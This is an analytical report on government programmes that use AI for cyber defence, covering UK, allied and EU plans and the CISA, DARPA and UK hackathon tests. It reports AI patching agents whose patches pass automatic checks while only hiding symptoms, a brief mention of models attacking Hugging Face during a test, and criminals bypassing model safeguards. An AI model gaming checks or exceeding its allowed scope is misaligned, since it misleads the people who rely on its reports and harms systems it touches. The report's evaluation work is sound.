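| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Shield challenge fund | £25 million | Support for British AI and cyber security companies |
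| Rest of Cyber Shield | £35 million | Using AI agents to improve national cyber defences, and planning a regulatory sandbox |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70 million | AI tools that look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the economy |

The AI Security Institute received another £120 million for testing and research on AI risks in general. This is more solid support than most American plans have had, since the Treasury specified each sum and its purpose. But £35 million is not much for a national system of agents that still needs basic research.

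The government is also putting more into looking for vulnerabilities than into the agents that would deal with them. The NERV Centre's work overlaps with national scanning, which already exists in some form. Telling a thousand organisations about exposed machines could do a lot of good if they have staff to respond. Otherwise it will add to the backlog that worried Marriott. Galbraith (2026) likewise argues in *UK's £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that both programmes depend on execution as well as technology.

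A regulatory sandbox would let companies test AI agents under a regulator's supervision. It could be an easy way to answer the questions about control and liability, which matter because an infrastructure operator will hesitate to authorise an agent if it doesn't know how the regulator will treat the agent's mistakes. For now the government is only working out what the sandbox should cover.

The October announcement came days after a set of flaws called PHP2Shell had forced government websites across Europe offline. Even so, Stan points out that the Treasury gave no date for deploying the tools and didn't say how far they would act without human oversight. The Treasury also didn't name a frontier developer as a partner for Cyber Shield. In the same announcement, it named OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of a new AI biosecurity laboratory, with up to £200 million in credits for using their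 models, so the government was evidently willing to publicise such deals once it had them.

The NCSC's description of the project has become a little narrower. In the agency's annual review, *Cyber Shield* (2026) introduces it as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response". This emphasises intruders, whereas Jarvis and the July outline began with vulnerabilities, but it is only a one-line summary and the agency may not intend any change. Haigh returned to the threat in early December in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, arguing that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

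The National Cyber Action Plan is the document most likely to set a schedule for the Cyber Shield, but it is almost a year late. The government first meant to publish it as a national cyber strategy by the end of 2025. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reports that ministers were close to releasing it in July, but Keir Starmer's resignation delayed it. They missed another date in mid-November and are now aiming for 9 December. Meanwhile, a House of Lords committee has warned that ministers seem complacent about potentially catastrophic threats, such as Russian, Chinese and Iranian cyberattacks. Infrastructure operators deciding whether to buy their own AI defences in 2027 still don't know when they might get the national ones, or what they would have to contribute.

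## Plans of other allied agencies

Most of what Australia, Canada and New Zealand published in 2026 about using AI for cyber defence is advice to other organisations. The European Union's plan includes funding and dates, although much of the funding is for research. All four must also decide how to get access to the leading American models and how much to rely on them.

### New Zealand: ordinary controls first

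New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), part of the country's signals intelligence agency, published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. The centre advised that effective security controls remain the best defence against newly found flaws, and listed familiar measures such as frequent patching and multi-factor authentication. It also suggested questions for senior leaders to ask their security staff, including how they would cope if they had to patch more often. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore had offered organisations similar help with planning in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 15 April.

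The New Zealand guidance suggests one specific defensive use of AI, which is for developers to have a frontier model review their code, and the open-source components it relies on, before they release an update. Fixing a flaw before release saves customers from installing a patch later. The suggestion doesn't apply to a small council that buys all its software, because it has no code to review.

NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI*, published on 18 June 2026, sets conditions for using AI models to review source code. The model should have only the access it needs, ideally in a test environment cut off from live systems, and experienced staff should validate its findings. NCSC-NZ also warned that a hosted AI service may send an organisation's source code to the vendor. It wants organisations to fix root causes and whole classes of flaws, because 40 versions of the same mistake come from one bad habit.

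In between, NCSC-NZ's *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) told government departments that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected". This is compatible with the advice on code review, since a department can use a good public model without waiting for access to a restricted one. NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) announced that the agency itself is using frontier models. A national centre has more reason to use them than most departments because it has to know what attackers may soon be able to do.

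### Australia's list of uses

NCSC-NZ adapted its advice to departments from Australian advice. The Australian Department of Home Affairs warned of a "vulnerability storm" and told agencies to apply the fundamentals consistently. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, the department referred them to the Essential Eight, a set of basic controls.

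The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also considers the fundamentals important, but wrote on 30 April that the new age of AI would require more. It pointed out that Mythos had found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release of Firefox. In May it published its main list of defensive uses, *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), with 37 entries grouped under the six functions of NIST's framework. The entries include finding forgotten machines on a network, working out how an attacker could combine several minor flaws, and drafting incident updates for executives.

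Recovery has the most entries (eight), although the American and British plans hardly mention using AI for it. After an attack, for example, a hospital has to decide which systems to restart first, because nobody can open patient records until the login service is running. A model could propose an order based on how the systems depend on each other, then compare each restored system with a record of its normal state.

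Australian authorities expect organisations to use AI ranging from frontier models to small features in existing security products. They advise against using a frontier model as a standalone defence and prefer security software, usually built as a pipeline, that limits and tests what the model does.

They also say that software may act alone only if the action is "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Disconnecting an employee's laptop could qualify, but rolling back a database would need a person's approval. Software can then respond quickly because people have decided what is acceptable before an attack, when they have time to think. In July, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that organisations should begin with lower-risk uses and extend autonomy only as their confidence grows and their safeguards improve.

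The guide provides no funding, but its questions for vendors would be a good starting point for measuring success. Buyers should ask for figures from real operations, such as the time taken to detect an intrusion and the number of false alarms, and should test the product on their own network.

Canada, New Zealand and Britain joined Australia in writing a new edition, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), published on 12 August. No American agency is listed as a co-author. The reason may be CISA's staff shortage more than any disagreement, since the paper's limits on AI autonomy are close to those CISA and the NSA endorsed in April.

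#### Securing AI and using it

The Australian guide has almost as many pages on securing AI tools as on using them. Some allied guidance deals only with securing AI. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions* is about protecting organisations from data theft, attacks on AI systems and employees' misuse of AI. The April guidance on agents, which Canada published as *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, is about adopting them safely for any purpose.

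Australia's information security manual has started to cover both securing AI and using it for cyber defence. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the March 2026 edition made executives more accountable for AI and restricted the use of an organisation's data for AI training. The June edition brought AI further into everyday security operations and software development.

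### Canada's Frontier AI Lab

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) advised leaders on 24 June to look at how AI could help them find exposed systems earlier, test their controls and respond faster. Its advisory *Frontier artificial intelligence* recommends moving from signature-based detection, which looks for known attacks, to detecting unusual behaviour. It also recommends "AI-native defences", such as agents that handle phishing reports. Operators of critical infrastructure should prepare for long periods without the internet, so they need defences that still work when a cloud-hosted model is unavailable.

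Canada has also tested frontier models in its own defensive work, which the agency describes in *An introduction to the Communications Security Establishment Canada's work on artificial intelligence*. Its Frontier AI Lab built a pipeline that turns public reports about threats into detection rules, the instructions that tell monitoring software what to flag. It uses two Anthropic models:

1. Opus 4.8 reads a report and drafts a rule.
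2. Mythos plans an attack of the kind described, sets up a test network and carries out several versions of the attack there.
3. Opus 4.8 checks which versions the rule caught, and tests the rule on real operational data for false alarms.
4. The models revise the rule and repeat the test until it catches the attacks reliably.
5. Analysts approve, change or reject the result.

In one example, the original rule caught two of five versions and the revised rule caught all five. The agency acknowledged that an attacker could still avoid detection by hiding traffic inside an encrypted connection. The test case produced eight new rules for live use. The pipeline took under an hour to do work that usually takes several hours to a week.

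The pilot makes detection much easier to verify than usual because the Lab staged the attacks and knows what happened on its test network. False alarms are harder to test for. In the published example, a new part of the rule raised none in three days of real data, but three days is too short to include a monthly backup. The attacks were also limited to those Mythos generated, and the agency doesn't say how many real intruders the new rules have caught.

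The models had considerable freedom inside the test network, although a person approved each attack in the example before it ran. An analyst must also review a rule before it goes live. Human approval makes sense here because one decision covers every future use of the rule, whereas approving individual alerts could take all day.

### What the five partners agree on

The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) issued a joint call to action on 22 June. The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The heads of CISA and the NSA's cybersecurity directorate were among the signatories. The call's five practical actions are to reduce exposure, patch faster, deal with legacy systems, strengthen access controls and prepare for incidents. None of the five requires AI, and the leaders acknowledged that none was new.

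A separate passage urges organisations to use AI to detect vulnerabilities earlier, improve software, watch for unusual behaviour and respond faster. The leaders didn't specify what kind of AI to use or how autonomous it could be, and they offered no money. The statement is mainly a sign that all five countries want defenders to use AI, which earlier guidance had left less clear.

Two months later, interior and security ministers from the same countries met in Sydney. In its communiqué, the Five Country Ministerial (2026) promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", partly to strengthen cyber security. The ministers gave no date and didn't say who would get access.

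### The European Union

The European Union has two main documents on the subject, both from July 2026. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), wrote recommendations for governments and defenders, and the European Commission adopted a programme of work.

#### ENISA and the authority gap

ENISA expects the number of known vulnerabilities to grow faster than organisations can fix them. One company told the agency that it had recorded about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the same quarter of 2026. Once it used tools based on frontier AI, it recorded about 500 a day.

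ENISA describes an "authority gap". In many organisations, a committee has to approve changes to important systems, and it can't meet in the few minutes that an automated attack may take. ENISA thinks critical service providers may therefore have to let software install patches automatically, and accept that some patches will break things. It weighs that risk against the "near-certainty" of an AI-driven breach. That phrase seems too strong for most flaws, since attackers exploit only a small share of those on record.

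ENISA also wants people to review AI's decisions during incidents, and it wants detection and response times to fall below ten minutes. Few organisations could do both overnight. Australia's rule partly addresses this by letting managers approve certain reversible actions in advance. Blocking a connection fits that rule well, but patching an industrial controller doesn't, because removing the patch may mean stopping the plant again.

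#### The Commission's action plan

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains nine key actions, five of them due by the end of 2026:

- a "blueprint" of criteria for giving European organisations access to AI with advanced cyber skills
- a secure platform for testing AI on defensive tasks, including on simulated infrastructure
- a pilot campaign matching open-source projects with sponsors who can lend staff or AI tools
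- a competition to develop AI that helps security teams fix vulnerabilities
- training for security professionals in using AI.

The competition is well aimed because the Commission chose to focus on fixing flaws, which is the slowest step. It observed that AI was improving faster at finding flaws than at helping to fix them, which favours attackers. The sponsorship scheme addresses the same problem by giving maintainers help as well as more reports of flaws.

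The testing platform may help small operators less because participants must bring their own access to a model and cover their own costs. A rural water company with neither model access nor the money to take part gains little directly, but it could still benefit from published guidance based on other participants' results.

The Commission says the EU is investing €200 million in AI for cyber defence and the security of AI systems by the end of its current budget period in 2027. The plan doesn't say how much goes to each. The total is larger than Britain's £60 million for Cyber Shield, but it supports research across the EU rather than one national system. Three research projects due to start at the end of 2026 will develop AI for monitoring, response and "self-healing" systems.

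| | Main defensive uses | Kind of AI | Autonomy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Reviewing code | Frontier models, but the most advanced are unnecessary | Staff validate findings | Advice |
| Australia | 37 uses across six functions | Frontier models, other language models and features in existing products | Only narrow, preapproved and reversible actions | Advice |
| Canada | Detecting unusual behaviour; writing detection rules | Anomaly detection and agents; frontier models in a pipeline | Analysts approve new rules | Advice and a working pilot |
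| ENISA | Ranking flaws, detecting intruders, responding | Machine-learning detection and advanced models | Human review, but perhaps automatic patching | Advice |
| European Commission | Fixing flaws; testing tools for detection and response | Open-source and frontier models | AI assists security teams | Programme with funds and dates |

### States without a frontier developer

A country without a leading AI company can buy finished services, negotiate access to a restricted model, or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Officials have encouraged all three options, and each has a different weakness.

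#### Buying services

Buying a security product with AI built in is the simplest option for an organisation with few specialists. Governments can also buy security services for other organisations. For example, the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of trusted private companies, can scan critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities and recommend patches.

The buyer then depends on the vendor, and often on a foreign model that the product runs on. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told boards to assess this reliance, including foreign ownership, control and influence. Its earlier list of questions for buyers includes which countries process their data, what happens if the AI fails, and whether they could move to another vendor.

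#### Negotiating access

Canada takes part in Project Glasswing, and its cyber agency gained access to the Mythos model in June, according to BetaKit's *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat “crises”*. Australia's partnership with OpenAI gives verified defenders advanced tools. A national agency with access can search widely used software for flaws and share what it finds, so a hospital, for example, may benefit without using the model itself.

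ENISA had to wait longer for access to Mythos. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported in June that Anthropic and ENISA were discussing secure arrangements. Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations after other US restrictions ended on 30 June. ENISA gained access in September, but not to the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't get Mythos 5.1 either, according to an insider, so even a close ally with a long record of testing such models can't count on getting the latest one.

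The Commission's blueprint is meant to make access more predictable, and will include a plan for what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws it. But it puts no new obligations on developers. Since August, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand access to a powerful model to assess its risks, which is different from letting a hospital use it for defence. ENISA sees Europe's incident reports, malware samples and other security data as another source of bargaining power. Developers might offer better terms in exchange for this data, but governments would first have to remove sensitive details and find a legal basis for sharing it.

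#### Running open-weight models

The Commission urges organisations to start running open-weight models on their own machines now to detect vulnerabilities and attacks. No outsider can switch off a model run this way, and confidential source code never has to leave the organisation.

Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed models, but ENISA reported in July that they might match then-current frontier models within 9 to 12 months. It also thought that experts could get comparable results from existing models, though that is less help to countries that are short of experts.

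The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) argues that the software around a model, which it calls a harness, can matter as much as the model. A harness plans the work, runs tools, checks results and can coordinate several models. The agency says mid-tier models with a good harness can achieve results comparable to those of top-tier models, and points to benchmark tests and free harnesses from Anthropic and Cisco. This is encouraging for smaller states, although a country with the best model can also use a good harness.

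How much the remaining gap matters depends on the attacker. A criminal group limited to open-weight models has no better AI than a defender using the same models. But a hostile state with its own advanced model, or a criminal who bypasses the safeguards on a commercial one, could find flaws that the defender's model misses.

#### Building a European model

The Commission also wants Europe to develop its own frontier models, so that it doesn't remain "a vulnerable user of frontier AI systems made elsewhere". The Commission has granted time on public supercomputers to a consortium that is building an open-source model, and plans to give defenders access to computing power for testing and running AI.

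It estimates that a full set of frontier capabilities would cost hundreds of billions of euros, most of which would probably have to come from private investors. New Zealand could not realistically spend that much, and even the EU has only begun consulting on a fund to attract the investment.

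## Government tests of AI for finding and fixing software flaws

Finding and fixing software flaws is the most commonly mentioned defensive use of AI in official plans. Three government tests give some idea of how well AI does this. CISA ran a pilot in 2023 and 2024 on Biden's orders, DARPA held a contest that ended in 2025, and the British government organised a month of hackathons in 2026.

| | Federal pilot | DARPA final | UK hackathons |
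|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI examined | Federal networks and a controlled test environment | Open-source programs in C and Java | Departments' public code |
| Flaws | Real on the networks, unspecified in the controlled tests | Mostly planted, some real | Real |
| People's role | Analysts operated the tools | None during the run | Staff built the tools and checked findings |
| Baseline | Products without AI, but no published figures | None in the contest; researchers added one later | None |
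| AI-written fixes | None reported | Yes | None reported |

When testers plant flaws in a program, they know where each one is, so they can count how many a system missed. Nobody knows how many real flaws a program has, so that count isn't possible for them, but finding a real flaw is better evidence that a system would be useful outside a test.

### The federal pilot

CISA wanted to know whether detection products that use AI work better than those that don't. According to CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection*, the agency chose a task with a testable definition of accuracy and focused on newer products, such as those built on large language models. Its staff tried the products during security assessments of federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment.

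CISA reached three conclusions:

- AI was most useful as a supplement to existing detection tools, not a replacement for them.
- Some products took analysts a long time to learn, for an improvement that might be negligible.
- Some were unpredictable in ways that were hard to troubleshoot.

The last problem is serious because if a scanner reports a flaw on Monday but not on Tuesday, an analyst can't tell whether somebody fixed the flaw or the scanner missed it.

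The design was sensible, but CISA's fact sheet doesn't name the products and contains no numbers, including for flaws found, flaws missed or false alarms. Its conclusions would fit a product that found slightly more flaws than its conventional rival, or one that found far fewer but caught a few that the rival had missed. The findings also cover only detection, although Biden had asked for a pilot of both detection and remediation.

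The results are also old, since CISA tested only products available by the end of 2023 and acknowledged that the tools were improving constantly. *CISA uses Anthropic AI to hunt flaws in federal code* (Tarre, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by July 2026 the agency's Attack Surface Evaluation team was running Anthropic's Mythos on federal source code and had found multiple vulnerabilities. Reading source code is a different task from assessing a network, so comparing the two pilots doesn't show how much AI improved between them. CISA could measure that by repeating its controlled tests with current products.

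### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran its contest with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health research. Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final. Each had built a "cyber reasoning system", which had to find and patch flaws with no human help.

The most detailed analysis is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the contest's database and the finalists' code. Several of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they also describe that team's failures.

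#### The rules

The systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 challenges. The organisers took the programs from open-source projects, preferring those important to infrastructure and healthcare. In some challenges a system had to search a whole program, but in most it looked only at a recent change. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand. They based these on old flaws but did not copy any, because a language model might have memorised a published flaw during training.

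| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers the flaw, as proof that it exists | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether someone else's bug report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| A bundle that links these results for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

Patches earned the most points of the first three because they help developers the most. Points fell with time, to half for the latest submissions. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy, but a team that was wrong half the time lost only 6 per cent of its score. Frequent false reports would be a bigger problem for a volunteer maintainer than this penalty reflects.

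#### How an entry worked

Most entries combined fuzzing, program analysis and language models. Fuzzing feeds a program malformed inputs. Program analysis uses conventional software to work out how the code fits together and which parts look risky. Language models read the code, write inputs and draft patches.

One planted flaw was in a program that handles PDF files, behind a step that unpacks compressed data. A typical entry might deal with such a flaw like this:

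1. The fuzzer alters sample PDFs at random. Most of the changes corrupt the compressed data, so the program rejects the files before it reaches the flaw.
2. Program analysis marks a function behind the unpacking step as risky.
3. A language model reads that function and writes a short Python script, which builds a correctly compressed file with dangerous content inside.
4. The system runs the program on this file. If the program crashes, the file is the proof. If it doesn't, the fuzzer can use the file as a better starting point.
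5. A model looks for the cause of the crash and drafts a patch.
6. Ordinary software rebuilds and tests the patched program. If anything fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

The model can work out the file format, which the fuzzer has no information about. The fuzzer is still needed because it is fast, and trying millions of inputs with the model would take a lot of computing power.

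#### What the teams found

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal counts come from DARPA (2024), and the counts for the final come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Some accounts say the final had 70 planted flaws, which was DARPA's figure before a correction.

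These totals combine the results of all the teams. The winner, Team Atlanta, correctly matched a proof with a patch for 34 flaws, so an agency that installed one system should expect results well below these totals. Better AI and looser restrictions both contributed to the rise between the two years. In the semifinal, teams could patch only flaws they had found themselves and had to run their systems in a far more restricted environment.

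DARPA credited the finalists with patches for 11 of the real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched, perhaps because the organisers confirmed more after the announcement. The results are impressive for systems working without human guidance, but they don't show how many real flaws the systems missed.

#### How much simpler tools could do

The contest had no baseline, so Zhang and colleagues made one by running an ordinary fuzzer on the same 63 flaws for up to six hours at a time. It found 34 of them. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs often have to follow stricter rules.

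The contest entries found 22 flaws that this fuzzer missed. The researchers attribute most of the advantage to language models, which could work out complicated file formats and use hints in recent code changes.

In the patching test, Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, fixed 33 flaws, and a small agent designed for security patches fixed 31. Together they fixed 36 different flaws. The contest entries fixed 16 that neither agent could, but failed on nine that at least one of the agents had fixed.

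The comparison favors the simple tools because the researchers pointed the fuzzer at the parts of each program that contained flaws and gave the patching agents an input that triggered each flaw. A contest entry had to find those parts and inputs itself while sharing its computers among dozens of tasks.

Many of the entries' losses came from ordinary engineering faults. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori, which finished second and third, stopped working partway through the final. Another produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed. A fourth was good at finding flaws but had a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. This matters for a government planning a permanent service, which will have to run for much longer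 than the final's 143 hours.

Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions. This gave Trail of Bits second place and cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

#### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Zhang and colleagues also had two people review each baseline-agent patch that had passed every automatic check. The reviewers found that 20 of the 53 from Claude Code (38 per cent) and 26 of the 57 from the security agent (46 per cent) were wrong.

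Some of the patches only hid the symptom. For instance, an agent might limit how many times an endless loop could repeat without correcting the mistake that caused it. Other patches changed what the program did. One patch to an image library stopped a crash but gave edges the wrong colour, and another introduced a memory leak.

The contest entries were more accurate on average, but their accuracy varied widely. All of one team's patches were correct, compared with 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's, 79 per cent of Trail of Bits' and less than a third of those from each of two other teams. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz the patched program again or have a model criticise the patch.

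This is the most worrying result for plans that involve automatic patching, such as Britain's Cyber Shield. Checking that a patch stops a crash is easy, but checking that the program still does everything it should is much harder. The agents' model use cost $341 in total, while the human review took two person-weeks, or 80 hours. At $50 an hour, the review would cost $4,000, nearly 12 times as much.

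Both agents used a model from February 2025, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes. Finding out how many fewer would require repeating the human review, because the automatic checks missed these errors.

#### What a flaw cost

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and compared this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay researchers who report flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the figure is the cost of one success of any kind (a proof, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle), so it is not the cost per flaw.

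The presentation gives total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted as found. This overestimates the cost per flaw for a single system, because seven teams searched the same code and often found the same flaws.

Trail of Bits (2025) provides a better estimate. It reported spending $181 per point, or nearly $40,000 for its 219 points. It proved and correctly patched 19 flaws, at about $2,100 each. That is still cheap if the alternative is weeks of a specialist's time, but it is 14 times the advertised figure and excludes the cost of two years of development and any human review.

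#### After the contest

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software. Four did so on the day of the results, and the other three were due to follow within weeks. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered $1.4 million in further prizes for using the systems on important real-world software.

The teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, when this extra round ended in March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. DARPA paid $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. The flaws found in this round are better evidence of practical value than the planted ones, although the teams were no longer working under contest conditions and had to adapt their systems, for example to write reports for people instead of only supplying data to a scoring program.

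Infrastructure operators have been slow to use the systems. Theori's Tyler Nighswander said his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators didn't understand how the technology would work on their systems, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, expects operators to benefit anyway, because their suppliers build open-source components into the equipment. Operators will still have to install the patches.

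Cost may be another obstacle for volunteer maintainers, who need tools that run on one machine. Nighswander's competitors and colleagues describe their tools as much cheaper than the big AI companies' models, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the contest versions ran on clusters of cloud computers and used hundreds of dollars of resources per challenge.

The biggest success with infrastructure so far is a project by Trail of Bits and the US health department to find flaws in medical devices. Trail of Bits had to build a new system for the project because device makers usually supply only machine code, which is harder for language models to analyze than source code. Owners of industrial controllers can expect the same difficulty.

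### The UK hackathons

British officials tested frontier models on their own code in spring 2026. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, organised the tests. Staff from nine government organisations met every week for a month and scanned public code repositories, where developers store source code online. Specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute worked with them.

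The teams produced 407 findings, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. The most serious could have let an attacker bypass a login, see private data or run code on a government machine. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses, and the centre saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

#### The six-stage pipeline

The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them design their own tools. One team sent each repository through six AI agents in turn, and each agent read and challenged the previous agent's work. The centre published the names of the stages but did not fully describe them, so the roles in this table are partly inferred.

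| Stage | Likely role |
|---|---|
| Triage | Choose the code and suspected flaws that deserve attention |
| Validator | Check that a suspected flaw is really there |
| Auditor | Look for other protections that make it harmless |
| Tracer | Follow the route from an attacker's input to the flaw |
| Judge | Decide how serious it is |
| Summary | Write up the result for staff |

In one case, the pipeline lowered the rating of a finding after determining that a backup mechanism existed. A single model asked to "find the flaws in this code" might well have stopped at its initial, more alarming assessment.

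A team member then checked every line, confirmed whether the weakness was exposed and dealt with false positives. This check couldn't recover real flaws that an agent had wrongly dismissed, and the centre doesn't estimate how often that happened. The team could have measured this by planting a few dozen flaws in a copy of the code, as DARPA did.

#### Conventional scanners first

Another team began with four conventional scanners. Gitleaks looks for passwords and keys left in code, Trivy looks for components with known flaws, Semgrep looks for risky code patterns, and Hadolint checks the files that describe how to package a program. Together the scanners produced a ranked list, which AI models then processed in three stages.

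The first treated the list as leads and read the source code around them, using standard catalogues of software weaknesses. The second looked for ways to combine findings into an attack, with a separate agent for each combination. The third checked whether the results were viable.

A model adds most to the scanners in the second stage. For example, one scanner might report an old password for a test database, and another might report a setting that lets the test machine connect to the live service. Either might be a low priority by itself, but together they could give an attacker a route to real records.

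A third department audited hundreds of its services and turned the lessons into five Claude Skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's model. This was less ambitious than building a new pipeline, but it let different staff repeat the same checks on every repository.

#### One of the critical flaws

The centre described one finding in detail. A key government service used GitHub Actions, which runs a developer's routine jobs automatically. The attack would have worked like this:

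1. An outsider posts a specially written comment on a proposed code change.
2. The comment starts an automatic job. GitHub's usual protections against unknown contributors don't apply, because they cover proposed changes and not comments.
3. The job copies text from the comment into its own settings.
4. A later step runs that text as a command.
5. The outsider can now try to steal the job's access keys and use them to tamper with the project.

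Each step looks fairly harmless on its own, so a tool that matches risky patterns could miss the flaw. The centre says the models could trace vulnerabilities from one service to another, and connect a service's purpose with its technical details, in ways that traditional scanners can't.

#### What £32 per finding leaves out

The nine organisations spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for their models. That is about £32 for each of the 407 findings, or about £1,400 per organisation for the month. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which offers a free alternative to the big companies' tools, warned in Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens and get little of value. The British figures suggest that careful teams can spend far less.

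However, the £32 average covers only the use of the model. The centre published no figure for the time staff spent building tools, attending hackathons, checking findings or writing patches. If checking each finding took one hour at £50 an hour, it would add £20,350 and raise the average to £82. If a critical flaw took three people a week to fix, the tokens would be a tiny part of the total cost.

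Some of the 407 findings were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had protected against, but the centre doesn't say how many. If only half were new, each new finding would have cost £64 in tokens.

The results also lack a baseline, because nobody reported how many of the 407 findings the conventional scanners would have produced alone. The team that ran scanners first could work this out for its own findings by comparing the two lists.

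#### Finding is not fixing

The centre learned that agents generate possible findings much faster than people can check them. Badly planned scans waste tokens on unimportant code, and weak filtering leaves already busy security staff to sort through the findings. Teams got better results when they chose their targets carefully and had the software remove low-confidence findings before anyone saw them.

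Confirmed flaws then joined the same repair queue as all the others. Departments used their existing procedures to decide what to fix, and patched the critical and high-risk issues they considered exploitable. The centre thinks AI may also help with patches, but only if it doesn't overwhelm the people who review them. Project Glasswing has run into the same bottleneck on a much larger scale.

### The second phase and Project Dromos

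The centre announced a second phase in June with more departments, more models and some closed code. Public code was easy to start with because departments had already checked it before publication and could share it with AI companies after little further review. Closed code may contain passwords or details of sensitive systems, and it could have more flaws because fewer people have looked at it. The government's *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* treats closed code as an exception that teams must justify, so the scans of public code should remain relevant to much of the government's newer software.

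On 1 December 2026 the government confirmed the combined results of two pilots, known as Project Dromos. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that they covered 548 repositories in 18 departments and produced 1,352 findings. If the total includes the 407 from the hackathons, the second phase added 945. The government has not published a breakdown by severity or department, so a missing security header could count the same in the total as the GitHub flaw.

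It is unclear how many of these flaws departments have fixed. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the pilots had "identified and addressed" more than 1,000 vulnerabilities. "Addressed" may include flaws that officials examined and decided not to fix, which is often reasonable but doesn't make the code safer. The December statement said only that departments had fixed all the critical ones.

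Outside researchers were still finding flaws in government code in November. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, reported more than 100 serious flaws. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, described leaked credentials and other weaknesses that ControlPlane found, possibly in the same research. The government's scans may have missed the flaws or not covered this code, or departments may have known about the flaws and not yet acted. Comparing the researchers' list with the 1,352 findings would show which explanation is right, and would be the first independent check on the programme.

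The government is putting another £24 million into finding and fixing flaws faster, particularly in higher-risk systems. This is more than 1,800 times the cost of the hackathons' tokens, so most of it will presumably go on other things. The programme will do more good if much of that money pays for repairs.

### Does the pipeline matter more than the model?

The British organisers concluded that "architecture matters the most". The best results came from giving models narrow tasks inside a structured pipeline. The organisers said many frontier and near-frontier models were about equally good at scanning code when the system was well designed, a finding consistent with the AI Security Institute's research.

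The Australian Signals Directorate takes a similar view of harnesses. If they are right, governments depend less on any one supplier.

The hackathons are weak evidence for the claim. Teams with different skills scanned different code, and a team with a good design may also have had the best engineers. The centre published no comparison of several models in the same pipeline.

DARPA's contest partly supports the claim. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models. It broke the work into small tasks, used mid-range models only where conventional tools fell short, and came second. But Theori, which let its models direct much of the work, would have beaten it if there had been no accuracy penalty.

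In the baseline patching test, however, the agent designed for security patches fixed slightly fewer flaws than the general coding agent, though both used the same model. A specialised design is evidently not enough by itself. The full contest entries fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could, but they also had far more computing power and could use several models, so the difference can't be attributed to design alone.

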